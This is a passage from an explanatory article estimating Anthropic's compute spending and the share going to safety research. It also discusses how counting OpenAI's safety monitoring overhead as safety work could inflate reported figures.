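The absolute trend is much clearer. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. If July was typical, and safety gets 6 percent of research computing, Anthropic now very probably spends more a year on computing for safety research than it spent on all computing in 2023. This holds as long as research takes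 up at least about 18 percent of the company's computing.

If research took up 55 percent of Anthropic's computing, as in Gan's model, safety would get about $1.3 billion a year, more than the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The estimate is rough, but it supports the view that companies pay for most safety research, even though safety research is a small part of what they do.

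Outsiders may eventually be able to check such figures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Anthropic called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, where they would have access to internal systems and data and monitor measurements like this one. The evaluators would still need a rule for deciding which projects count as safety research.

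That rule could matter more than any change in research. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to computing use (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The monitoring is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, and it is a precaution rather than research. But suppose a company used 6 of every 100 units of research computing for safety and then added 20 units of monitoring. If it counted the monitoring as safety, its reported share would rise from 6 percent to about 22 percent with no increase in safety research.
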